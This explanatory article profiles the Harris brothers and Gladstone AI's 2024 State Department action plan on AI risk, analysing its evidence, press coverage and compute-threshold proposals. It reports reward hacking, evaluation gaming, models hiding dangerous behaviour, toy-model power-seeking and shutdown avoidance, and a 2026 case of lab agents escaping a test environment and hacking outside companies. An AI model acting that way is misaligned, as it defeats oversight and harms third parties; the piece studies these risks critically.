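# Jeremie and Edouard Harris: from an AI startup to national-security advice on AI risk

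## From SharpestMinds to briefing governments, 2016 to 2022

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, Canadian brothers who trained as physicists, founded Gladstone AI with Mark Beall, a former US Defense Department official. The company briefs and trains government officials on advanced artificial intelligence. In 2020 the brothers were still running a startup that helped people find work in data science. Less than four years later, they had written a plan for the US State Department that would make it a crime to train AI models with more than a set amount of computing power.

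Jeremie and Edouard Harris came from the industry that the plan would restrain. Their startup went through Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley programme that funds and coaches young companies, while Sam Altman, better known as the head of OpenAI, ran it. TIME reported in March 2024, in *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, that the brothers point to this history as evidence that they have the industry's interests at heart.

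### Terms

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model does its task well. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Training takes a great deal of arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of operations, or FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes ten times as much arithmetic as a run of 10²³. Scaling means making models more capable by training larger ones with more data and computing power, rather than finding a better design. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems.

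Those labs are working towards artificial general intelligence, or AGI. TIME used the term for a hypothetical technology that could do most tasks at least as well as a human. The Harrises' 2024 plan defined it more strictly, as AI that outperforms humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains.

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If this fails in a sufficiently capable system, the result could be loss of control, in which the system pursues some other goal and nobody can stop it. The brothers treat weaponization as a separate risk, in which the AI does what a person asks, but that person wants to carry out a catastrophic attack.

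### SharpestMinds

Jeremie told the story of the first company in SuperDataScience's *AGI* (2022), a podcast interview with the data scientist Jon Krohn. Jeremie had dropped out of a doctorate in quantum mechanics and Edouard had finished a PhD. Both could write code, so they built an elaborate restaurant recommendation engine, which Jeremie now describes as "a product that no one actually wants". Several other failures followed. They noticed that their friends from graduate school, many of them physicists, needed extra skills to get hired, and this led them to start SharpestMinds. Jeremie says the company was founded in 2016. Krohn said SharpestMinds started about a year later, which would fit a firm that began with restaurants and then changed its product.

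SharpestMinds sold one-to-one mentoring to people who wanted jobs in data science and machine learning. Mentees paid nothing at first. Under an income-share agreement, they owed a percentage of their salary after getting a job, and nothing if they never got one. MentorCruise, a rival service, listed SharpestMinds' price as 5% to 10% of salary over 12 months, so someone hired at $80,000 would pay between $4,000 and $8,000.

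Coding schools already used income shares, but Jeremie criticized them for behaving like investors with a large portfolio. A school that bets on hundreds of students can neglect any one of them, while a mentor with a single mentee has pay that depends on that person getting hired. The arrangement also gave working engineers at large technology companies a reason to teach jobseekers, who could not have paid them enough from savings. Jeremie acknowledged that even under this arrangement, when a student fails to find work, nobody can say for certain whether the student or the teaching was at fault. He thought this uncertainty allowed a good deal of profiteering in the training business.

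The company joined Y Combinator's winter 2018 batch. Altss' *SharpestMinds*, an investor database entry, now lists it as acquired, and by March 2024 Jeremie was also calling it a "now-acquired" company.

### GPT-3

By Jeremie's account, the brothers were worried about AI before they started SharpestMinds. Recalling it seven years later, he told Krohn that they had read a long post about AI on the blog Wait But Why around 2015, and that it introduced them to the idea of a catastrophic risk to civilisation. But the businesses they built over the next five years dealt with restaurants and careers.

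OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model, in May 2020. Jeremie explains its importance by contrasting it with earlier AI systems, which were narrow. A program that tagged faces in photographs could do nothing else, and this made it easy to dismiss talk of general intelligence. OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict the next word in a text, like the autocomplete on a phone, but the same model could translate, write essays, answer questions, produce some computer code and do simple sums. If training on a simple task at large scale produced general abilities, a larger scale might produce more of them, and a company could buy scale. The brothers then asked what would happen if systems kept growing tenfold every year, which would make them a thousand times larger in three years.

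In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, a 2024 interview, Jeremie said that GPT-3 had led him and Edouard to expect "a radical acceleration in AI capabilities". He credited their technical background and conversations with friends at the frontier labs, including OpenAI. Those friends knew things about the next models that outsiders did not, but they were not a neutral sample of opinion, because their companies had staked their future on scaling.

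The written record from the time is thinner than the recollections but broadly consistent with them. Edouard was active on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people discuss AI risk. In one exchange from those years about whether AI progress is smooth, he argued that a given ability may well improve smoothly with model size, but that labs increase size in large steps, and a single step can carry a model halfway up the curve. He thought this had happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic. He worried that a lab might one day reach a high level of a far more dangerous ability "with no detectable warning shot beforehand". Another participant found it suspicious that the sudden changes always seemed to be the ones nobody could measure. Edouard partly agreed, but replied that arithmetic, at least, has benchmarks.

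He also made an argument about the burden of proof that helps explain much of what the brothers did next. He could accept that people who expect AGI soon should have to make their case, but he thought that people who want to wait before acting should have to justify waiting. Someone who prepares too early has lost little, while someone who assumes there are decades to spare may be caught unprepared. This argument is persuasive for precautions that require little sacrifice. It gets weaker as they require more, and a ban on large training runs requires a lot.

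Around the end of 2021 the brothers launched *AI Tracker*, a website that catalogued very large models and their likely risks to public safety. The announcement described a "race to scale" in which spending on AI hardware now led quickly to expected profit, which led to more spending, and some developers had begun to present their models as a matter of national "AI sovereignty". Edouard added that he knew of nobody who had correctly predicted what a model ten times larger could do. When a reader asked for estimates of the return on investment in large models, he declined to publish any, partly because they might encourage more investment. Another reader objected that the companies were disclosing less and less. Edouard agreed that the public numbers were only lower bounds, "and plausibly, very weak ones".

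The site covered only present misuse and the near-term risks of somewhat larger models, and left out human extinction. Jeremie was less reserved in April 2022, when he told Krohn that AGI was very likely by 2030 or 2035.

### The podcast

Jeremie's podcast shows the same shift week by week. It started in about 2020 as Mind the Machines, a SharpestMinds production that gave career advice to would-be data scientists and ran for five episodes. The founder of Towards Data Science, a popular online publication about the field, then suggested working together, and the show took the publication's name.

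By 7 April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3, Jeremie Harris was writing about the risk of human extinction from AI. In *Existential risk from AI*, Harris (2021) introduced the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who doubts that superhuman AI is close. He reminded readers that earlier episodes had covered the argument that such an AI might wipe out humanity if it were slightly misaligned with human values. This is better evidence of his concern than anything he said later, because he had no AI safety company to promote at the time. An editor's note on the same page describes him as still helping to run SharpestMinds, but according to a biography accompanying a later interview, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Safety with Jeremie Harris*, he left in 2020 to work on AI safety. The note may have been out of date, but more likely he left more gradually than the biography suggests.

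Later guests on the theme included Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who discussed his book on AI risk in Towards Data Science's *Scary Smart*. The podcast's last guest was Edouard, on 12 October 2022, in Towards Data Science's *Advanced AI may tend to seek power by default* (2022).

A week later Jeremie closed the show with a half-hour talk of his own, Towards Data Science's *TDS Podcast Finale* (2022). He opened with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. He gave GPT-3 as an example, then turned to catastrophic risk, with the standard example of an AI that makes paper clips regardless of the consequences, and to reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. His case for danger rested on his case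 for scaling, so a listener who doubted that larger systems would keep improving had little reason to accept the rest. The show notes referred listeners to 80,000 Hours, a careers site, for advice on working in AI safety and policy, whereas two years earlier the career advice had been about data science jobs.

His next show was the Gladstone AI podcast, which was more or less a spoken version of *AI Tracker*. Towards Data Science announced that each weekly episode would explain one new AI model in plain English, covering its uses, its possible abuses and its implications for alignment.

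### Measuring power

Fear of losing control of AI is based largely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate steps, such as staying switched on or gaining resources, will probably help a capable system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is. In 2022 Edouard tested this idea in small simulated worlds.

He took his measure of power from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*. Roughly, a position is powerful if an agent that starts there could do well at many different goals. To compute it, give every state of the world a random reward, work out the best total the agent could collect from its starting state, and average this over all the ways the rewards might have fallen. Then subtract the reward of the starting state itself, which the agent can't influence, and rescale:

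POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × (V*avg(s, γ) − E[D])

Here s is the starting state, V*avg is the average best total reward, and E[D] is the average reward of a single state. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count, so an agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted.

If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, a far-sighted agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can choose between two states to stay in permanently, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. With three, it is 3/4. The power comes from having options, and the calculation doesn't assume a drive to dominate. In one small example world, Turner and colleagues showed that ten out of eleven reward functions make it best for a far-sighted agent to avoid a particular state. If that state stands for being switched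 off, avoiding shutdown is best under most goals.

Edouard Harris first put a single agent in a maze. For a short-sighted agent, power was about equal at every junction, lower in the corridors and lowest at the dead ends. For a far-sighted agent, power was concentrated in a few cells near the middle, within easy reach of the whole maze. This already suggested that two far-sighted agents could come into conflict, because they would value the same few places.

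The next experiment placed two agents on a three-by-three grid. One represented a human and learned first, as if alone. The other represented an AI and then learned the best possible play against the human's fixed behavior. When both had identical goals, they valued every arrangement of the board identically. When Edouard drew their goals independently, with no built-in opposition, the arrangements that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less, with a correlation of about −0.5. This happened even though the agents could share a cell and so could not block each other. Under his method of mixing the two cases, the conflict disappeared only when the goals themselves had a correlation of about 0.2.

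The third instalment, *Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022), used a larger world in which the agents could obstruct one another. Edouard told a reader that a far-sighted AI agent in that world valued being able to trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, although in the case he described the AI preferred to keep its own options open.

Edouard called the series "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", which is generous. The software calculated optimal behaviour for randomly chosen goals; nobody trained a neural network like GPT-3 and watched what it did. The result therefore describes the shape of the grid and the distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues were more careful on this point, cautioning that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in realistic tasks and that their theorems do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.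 They also had to assume that rewards follow the same distribution in every state, because a tailored distribution could make any part of a world look attractive.

Readers of the posts also raised objections. One asked why anyone should average over all possible goals, when a machine built purely to make paper clips could be useless at everything else and still be powerful in the ordinary sense. Edouard answered that such a machine would first collect general-purpose resources, as a machine built to make thumbtacks would, and only later use them for its own particular goal. He conceded more about the two-agent model, accepting that it suits the limiting case in which an AI learns vastly faster than people do, but is not much use for the period before that. He also called it weak where the agents have imperfect information about each other.

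*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that the core idea has at least some truth but probably doesn't predict much, because one often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. So the grid experiments support the claim that a system would probably compete with us if it planned far ahead, played almost perfectly and had goals unrelated to ours. They provide no evidence about whether labs are building such systems.

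### Gladstone AI and the first briefings

Accounts of when Gladstone AI began vary between 2021 and 2022. GZERO Media places its founding in the year before the State Department commissioned Gladstone's report in November 2022, which gives 2021. But in April 2022 Krohn introduced Jeremie as having "recently co-founded" Mercurius, an AI safety company, and Edouard's contact address for *AI Tracker* was also at Mercurius. The Gladstone name was in use by October 2022. Most likely, the work began in 2021 under the Mercurius name and press reports later applied the Gladstone name to all of it. Beall was Gladstone's chief executive at first and later left to campaign for AI legislation.

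The briefings began in 2021. By April 2022, Jeremie had spoken to senior members of the Canadian cabinet, to the UK Cabinet Office, and to the US departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security. On the podcast of the magazine Policy Options, he also presented a plan for the Canadian federal government to monitor AI. The work involved a lot of cold emails. He told SuperDataScience that the work went best when he started with problems officials could already see and then moved to the long-term risks. He expected that the world would eventually put AI in the same class of risk as nuclear and biological weapons.

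The brothers told TIME that many officials at the early briefings agreed the risks were significant, but said that dealing with them was another team or department's job. It is hard to judge how strongly these officials agreed, because they could do so without having to act, especially if they saw the problem as someone else's. In a forum comment, Edouard Harris (2025) recalled that as late as 2023 "you'd be lucky to find a single individual among a phalanx of skeptics" in a government office.

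In late 2021 the Harrises found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose teams already had a mandate across agencies to deal with dangers from emerging technologies, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. By Jeremie's account in GZERO Media, they "happened upon" a team there that understood why larger models mattered, a year before the release of ChatGPT. Jeremie and Beall briefed the Bureau, and in October 2022 it invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the contract.

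## The State Department report: how it was made, its evidence and its press coverage

The contract dates from November 2022 and was worth $250,000, according to public records cited by TIME. That was not much money for a four-person company to do more than a year of work. OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month, so the Bureau had asked for the study before most people had used a chatbot of that kind.

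On 3 November 2023 Gladstone submitted a 128-page background study, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023), which described the technology, the companies and the risks. The 247-page action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), reached the State Department on 26 February 2024, and Gladstone published it on 11 March. Harris, Harris and Beall wrote that the plan took thirteen months and drew on conversations with more than two hundred people, including officials from the US, British and Canadian governments; large cloud companies; AI safety organisations; security and computing experts; and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs. Egan's CNN article, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, also listed specialists in weapons of mass destruction.

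The State Department paid for the plan but did not adopt it. On the first page, the authors take responsibility for the contents and say their views do not reflect those of the department or the US government. A department official told CNN the same thing. When TIME asked whether the Bureau had added AI to the risks it monitors, the department did not answer.

### The case for two risks

In the survey, Harris and colleagues wrote that the computing power behind leading models was growing more than fourfold a year, and that nobody could predict which abilities larger models would have. Developers could not even list everything an existing model could do. OpenAI did not design GPT-4 to write malware, for example, but the model learned to write code, which includes malware. So a company may release a model without knowing that it is dangerous.

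The survey's discussion of weaponization covers cyberattacks on infrastructure, mass disinformation, drone swarms, fraud with cloned voices, and help with biological or chemical weapons. The authors worried most about how little it costs to adapt a finished model. Training GPT-4 cost at least $40 million by the estimates they cite. But after Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, researchers spent about $600 on further training and got a system that came close to ChatGPT at several tasks. Experiments had also shown that further training can strip the safety measures from an open model, even by accident and for less than a dollar. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them. The authors thought it very likely that within three years AI systems would show at least some of the abilities they feared, such as carrying out catastrophic malware attacks or helping to design bioweapons.

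Their case for loss of control has three steps. First, developers cannot write down exactly what they want, which can lead to reward hacking. OpenAI once trained a model on a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle in one corner, smashing into things for points, instead of finishing the race. Second, a system may learn the wrong goal even when the measure is correct. In another game, researchers always put the coin in the same place during training. When they moved it, the AI ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Third, instrumental convergence would give a capable system with a wrong goal reason to resist correction. The authors concluded that such a system, left to run, would "necessarily cause large-scale physical destruction".

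The games are good evidence for the first two steps, at a small scale. The last step rests mostly on theory and on toy worlds like Edouard's grids, and "necessarily" is a much stronger claim than they support. Harris and colleagues were more careful in the action plan, where they called both the timescale and the degree of risk "highly uncertain".

On this account, competition between the labs makes both risks worse. If the first company to reach AGI will take most of the profit, every lab has a reason to train its next model now and little commercial reason to spend on safety. Less caution makes loss of control more likely. It also leaves the weights poorly guarded, so a foreign government could steal a model and weaponize it without paying to train it. This weakens the common argument that the United States must race to stay ahead of China, because a lead is worth little if a rival can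 copy it.

The plan gave two main reasons for not leaving the matter to the companies. First, the heads of the labs had publicly acknowledged the dangers but were speeding up anyway, because a lab that slowed down alone would lose ground. Second, the labs' own safety tests prove less than they seem to. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024), published in TIME, reports the plan's warning that a developer who knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, and that it is easier to teach a model to hide a dangerous behaviour than to remove it. A test can find a dangerous ability but cannot show that there is none. This point is sound, but it is a problem for regulators too, since a government agency would have to rely on much the same tests. That probably helps explain why the plan also proposed limits on computing power, which an agency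 can measure.

### What the lab employees said

The argument about incentives would hold without the interviews, which were supposed to show that the labs really were behaving this way.

One employee worried that their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Perrigo quoted the phrase "lax approach to safety", which was Gladstone's wording, not the employee's. Another said that their lab expected AGI soon but had too little in place to contain it. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab judged that it was gaming its evaluations. Someone at a well-known lab told Gladstone that releasing a particular next-generation model openly would be "horribly bad", because it could "break democracy" if someone used its persuasive abilities in an election. According to the 2023 survey, researchers also said that company lawyers were stopping them from mentioning catastrophic risk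 in their papers.

Edouard repeated a running joke from inside one lab that its security was so poor it was doing more for America's adversaries in AI than they were doing for themselves. The plan states that, in the private judgment of many technical staff, security at many frontier labs was "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker". Three months earlier, in the survey, the authors had presented almost the same statement as their own assessment. They may have talked to more people in between, but they gave no figure more specific than "many".

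Later stories were further removed from the source. In June 2024, The Washington Times (2024) reported that Gladstone had learned of people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. It also carried an anecdote that was at least third-hand, in which Edouard relayed an insider's account of a conversation between an AI worker and a security official who seemed to know little about Chinese technology theft.

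Edouard wrote that Gladstone's team went past the labs' policy staff and leaders to individual researchers, and that many "came forward" on condition of anonymity. Jeremie told Perrigo that the project had become "a de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Researchers who were content with their employers had no such concerns to report, so the sample almost certainly leans towards the worried. Edouard also said that he and his colleagues had gone in looking for reasons to change their minds, which may well be true but does not affect who chose to talk to them.

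The employees had good reason to stay anonymous. Jeremie said many of them expected to lose their influence over important decisions if they went public. But Gladstone also left out the names of the labs, and a company can't answer a charge without knowing which lab is accused. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME.

In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticized this evidence, although he mostly agreed with Gladstone's picture of the labs. He had agreed before reading the report, and he thought the report gave an informed sceptic no reason to change position. For the claim that labs were unprepared for loss of control, he counted three anonymous accounts out of about 200 conversations. A sceptic could fairly assume that these came from the three most worried people, telling their worst stories. He wanted to know what percentage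 of those interviewed thought their own lab was unprepared.

He was right to ask, but 200 is the wrong number to divide by because it includes civil servants and employees of cloud companies, who could not know how a lab runs its tests. If only 30 of the 200 worked at frontier labs, three complaints would be one in ten, which is harder to dismiss. Gladstone did not give the number of lab employees in its summary. In a reply posted under the essay, Gladstone welcomed the criticism in general and corrected Mowshowitz about the compute thresholds, but gave no count. Confidentiality can't be the whole reason, because a percentage of a group of 30 would not identify anyone.

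In January 2024, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) published a survey of 2,778 researchers who had papers in leading AI conferences and journals. A survey like this can measure how many researchers are worried and how many are not, but it could not have uncovered a gamed evaluation. Interviews are better for that, and Gladstone's accounts are best read as leads that someone with legal powers could have followed up.

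One of the worries has since gained some support. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident shows that a leading lab's containment could fail in roughly the way an anonymous employee had feared, though it does not confirm what that employee said about an unnamed lab more than two years earlier.

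### The 4% to 20% estimates

Egan reported that Gladstone had asked experts at frontier labs how likely it was that an AI incident during 2024 could have "global and irreversible effects". Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone called the estimates informal and probably subject to significant bias.

Edouard described the question differently in the thread that Mowshowitz reproduced. He wrote that in December 2023 the team polled "a handful" of researchers on the chance that "we end up on a path to a catastrophic AI outcome" during 2024. The lowest and highest answers from perhaps five people are weak evidence of what lab staff in general believed.

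The wording also matters, because the world could start on a path to catastrophe in 2024 with no visible effects until years later. Even CNN's version is loose, since, as Mowshowitz pointed out, an ordinary election can have global and irreversible effects. He thought 4% to 20% would be absurdly high for human extinction within the year. For a disaster that killed a thousand people or did $200 billion of damage, his own estimate was near the low end of that range.

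2024 passed without an AI catastrophe. It is tempting to treat this as a refutation, so it is worth working out how much it counts for. Take the reading least favourable to the researchers, on which they were predicting a visible disaster within the year. Someone who says 20% is also saying that there is an 80% chance of a quiet year, and someone who says 4% gives a quiet year 96%. Now suppose that a reader began 2024 undecided, with even odds between two views: that the risk was 20%, and that it was practically zero. After a quiet year, the probability of the 20% view is

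(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 1.00) ≈ 0.44

The reader's confidence should fall from 50% to 44%, or only to 49% with the 4% estimate. If the risk stayed at 20% every year, there would still be about an even chance of three quiet years in a row. At 4%, there would be about an even chance of seventeen.

On Edouard's wording, an uneventful year is even weaker evidence against the researchers' estimates, since the path might not yet have led anywhere. That also makes the estimates close to untestable. The poll shows little more than how a few insiders felt in December 2023.

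### "Extinction-level threat"

TIME had the plan before publication and ran two stories on 11 March, one on the recommendations and one on the lab employees. The main headline said the US must move to avert an "extinction-level" threat. CNN used the same phrase in its headline that week.

The phrase comes from the full document, where it describes a worst case. Readers of the thirteen-page summary could easily have missed the idea, because the main text refers to "catastrophic" risks and a footnote explains that these go up to and include human extinction. GZERO Media highlighted that footnote. TIME also gave its story a shorter title, "AI Poses Extinction-Level Risk, State-Funded Report Says", which left out that this was a worst case and presented a possibility as a fact.

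CNN similarly left out the opening words of an example from the 2023 survey, in which a user types a command to crash the North American electrical grid and the AI produces a workable attack. The omitted words were "In the limit", meaning AI at the far end of its development.

Outlets differed in how clearly they distinguished the contractor from the government. CNN gave the official's disclaimer in its fourth paragraph, and TIME's main story quoted the one from the report's first page in its fifth. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* wrote only that the State Department had commissioned the report, and left extinction out of its headline. Gladstone encouraged the association with the government. Its announcement, reposted in beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI*, named the State Department in the first sentence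 and called the work a "first-ever assessment". Edouard's thread opened by saying that things were worse than they had thought and that "nobody's in control". The plan's summary is much more modest, and warns that some of the recommendations may be flawed and need checking by experts.

The White House did not take up the report's findings. A spokesperson told CNN that President Biden's executive order on AI was the most significant action any government had taken, and urged Congress to legislate. Beall had a more direct interest in the publicity, because on the day the report came out he launched a political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety, to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of the year. TIME reported this, but CNN and VentureBeat did not.

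None of these stories quoted an independent expert about the quality of the evidence. CNN also cited earlier warnings, such as computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction from AI within three decades. This made the report look better supported but did not test its evidence. TIME quoted only one outside specialist, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and asked him about the proposed rules.

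## The 2024 proposals, the objections and what governments did

The rule TIME asked Greg Allen about was a legal limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. It was the most severe part of a long programme, which Harris and colleagues divided into five "lines of effort", from steps a president could order quickly to a treaty.

### The five lines of effort

The first line was for the executive branch and covered the next one to three years. The government would set up an observatory to track advanced AI, a task force to coordinate agencies, and interim safety and security rules for developers. It would also control exports of chips and other parts of the AI supply chain. The authors wanted to start with executive action because they thought AI could advance faster than ordinary lawmaking. They listed four existing laws that might give the president enough authority, including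 the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, but conceded that these might not apply. In that case, they proposed asking the companies to comply voluntarily.

The second line covered preparedness, including training for officials, a list of warning signs of an AI incident, and contingency plans for particular scenarios. The third would fund technical standards and safety research, including research on alignment methods that would still work on AGI. Some of this research could use public models, some would need access to the labs' private models, and some would be classified.

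The fourth line needed Congress to act. A new Frontier AI Systems Administration would write rules and license the training and release of powerful models. Developers would have a legal duty of care, including protecting their model weights from theft, and anyone who defied an order to stop could go to prison. In an emergency, the agency could suspend licences or halt development across the industry. Companies could sue for their losses if the emergency turned out not to justify those measures.

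The last line would extend these measures abroad through a treaty, with an International AI Agency to check that countries complied. The United States and its allies would also jointly control the supply chain, so that countries outside the treaty would struggle to get the hardware.

"Defense in depth", the plan's title, is a security term for using several overlapping controls so that no single failure is fatal. If a lab's tests miss a dangerous ability, good security may still prevent the theft of the model's weights. If someone steals them anyway, a shortage of chips limits what the thief can build next. This works best when the controls fail for unrelated reasons. In Gladstone's plan, the licences, the export controls and the treaty all use computing power as a measure of danger, so anything that makes it a worse measure weakens all three.

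### Breakout time and the licensing tiers

The plan based the strictness of the licences on a breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the current best. Arms-control specialists use "breakout" similarly, for the time a country would need to produce material for a bomb. A longer breakout gives governments more time to notice and respond, so the contingency planners in the second line would say how much warning they needed, and the regulator would set its limits to match. In the plan's example, the limits were meant to make training an equivalent of GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

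A simplified calculation gives a sense of scale. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 18 months is about 4.7 × 10⁷ seconds:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ 4.7 × 10⁷ ≈ 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in early 2024, could do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If training used 40% of that, about 1,100 chips would be enough. Meta planned to own 350,000 by the end of that year, and those chips could in principle do the same work in under two days. An 18-month breakout was therefore possible only if the regulator knew what the owners of large clusters were doing with them.

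This illustration assumes that the actor trains as inefficiently as OpenAI did. With a method that needed a tenth of the arithmetic, the same 1,100 chips would take less than eight weeks. A regulator planning for the worst case would have to allow much less computing power than the simple calculation suggests, which helps explain why the plan's example tiers were so low.

| Tier | Training compute (FLOP) | Treatment in the example | Models in this range |
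|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ | No licence | Most AI systems |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Developer must test the model; a high score moves it to Tier 3 | GPT-3 |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ | Developer needs permission to train and release, and must protect the weights | GPT-3.5 |
| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Nobody may train it for now | GPT-4, Gemini Ultra |

The test for Tier 2 was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and a score of 70% counted as high. A Tier 2 developer could also volunteer to follow the Tier 3 rules in return for protection from strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful.

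GPT-4 had been on sale for a year when the plan came out. Under these tiers, OpenAI could not lawfully have trained it, unless the estimate of its compute was more than twice the true figure. TIME described the example ceiling as just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, which would have kept the frontier where it was, whereas the tiers would have pushed it back.

### The dispute over the thresholds

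Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI policy specialist Ben Brooks both thought the example thresholds were far too low. Mowshowitz supported requiring permission above one level and banning models above a higher one. But he saw no political path to banning models already in use, and he thought banning only new ones would give the existing models a permanent monopoly. He would have required licences from 10²⁵ or, more realistically, 10²⁶ FLOP, and thought the lowest sane level for a ban was 10²⁷, a hundred times higher than the example.

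Edouard Harris replied that critics had misread the numbers, which were "solely examples". He said they showed how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds from the plan's principles, and that any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction and regretted missing it, but thought the warning that the numbers were examples had to appear wherever a reader might see them alone. Even then, he expected an example to be taken as a proposal, writing that "of course it will be treated like one".

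Harris was right about the text, since even the summary says that regulators should set their own thresholds. His defence is weaker on the substance, because if the numbers follow from the principles, someone who finds a ban on GPT-4 unreasonable has reason to doubt the principles, or at least the 18 months and the worst-case assumptions. Harris did not say which of these he would relax to raise the ceiling.

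Another reader defended low compute thresholds, arguing that legislators rarely tighten a threshold once it exists and that better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. A limit meant to stop dangerous models in the future might therefore have to exclude GPT-4 today. This argument for the example is coherent, but a government that followed it would have to ban a product that millions of people already use without disaster.

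Allen mainly doubted that the proposal was politically feasible. He told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to ban large training runs without some outside shock. Mowshowitz replied that a year or two earlier, before such a shock occurred, Allen would probably have called even a reporting requirement unlikely.

### Open weights, better algorithms and China

The plan also called for the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights. Gladstone AI had argued in its 2023 survey that open models were sometimes less than a year behind the best private ones, and that the result was "an irreversible proliferation of increasingly weaponizable AI systems". When Allen asked whether a US ban would simply make the open-source community move abroad, the authors replied that a release cannot be undone.

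That explains why a government might want a ban, but it does not answer Allen's objection. Releasing a model from Paris is just as irreversible as releasing one from California, and an American ban would give the US government less influence over the Paris model. The proposal makes sense mainly if other countries adopt it too, so the fourth line depends on the fifth more than their order suggests.

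Better algorithms would weaken a limit on training compute even with a treaty. Analysts at CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Part of this comes from cheaper hardware, which lets more people afford large runs but does not affect a limit counted in FLOP. The rest comes from better algorithms. If a new method needs a tenth of the arithmetic, developers can use Tier 3 compute to train a model that once needed Tier 4. A legal limit also gives researchers an extra reason to look for such methods.

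The plan listed algorithmic progress among its open problems and proposed controls on publishing research that makes training more efficient, which Mowshowitz thought went too far. A more modest remedy is to test what models can do. LawAI (2025), a legal research institute advising a California working group, called compute thresholds an excellent first filter and recommended combining them with capability tests. The MMLU rule was a crude version of this combination. It would have caught an efficient small model, but only if the model had used enough compute to reach Tier 2.

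Mowshowitz also asked why China would sign a treaty written by the United States and its allies to control the chips. If China stayed out, strict limits in the United States would help it catch up, unless the allies could cut off its supply almost completely. The plan implicitly relied on leverage, since very few companies can make advanced chips and most are in allied countries. Mowshowitz doubted that this would be enough. Enforcement has been difficult. In December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that, in hearings, members of Congress had questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it.

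Mowshowitz thought the plan did not address the best argument against regulation, which is that governments are bad at it. Congress may change even a well-designed law before passing it, and the agency may end up serving the largest companies. He still preferred regulation to doing nothing.

### From reporting rules to deregulation, 2023 to 2025

When Gladstone published the plan, the main federal rule was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but not to get permission for them. That threshold was ten times the level at which a ban would have applied in the plan's example.

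Beall tried to get Congress to go further. His group, Americans for AI Safety, was a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Congress did not pass the safety law the group wanted by the end of 2024, and it is unclear what the group did afterwards.

The closest counterpart to the supply-chain regime was the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while a second group faced caps meant to keep it at least a generation behind the frontier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* puts that frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP under the rule. The framework angered allies and partners, whose cooperation the 2024 plan had depended on. President Trump rescinded the framework and, according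 to CNAS (2025), moved from restricting American AI abroad to promoting it.

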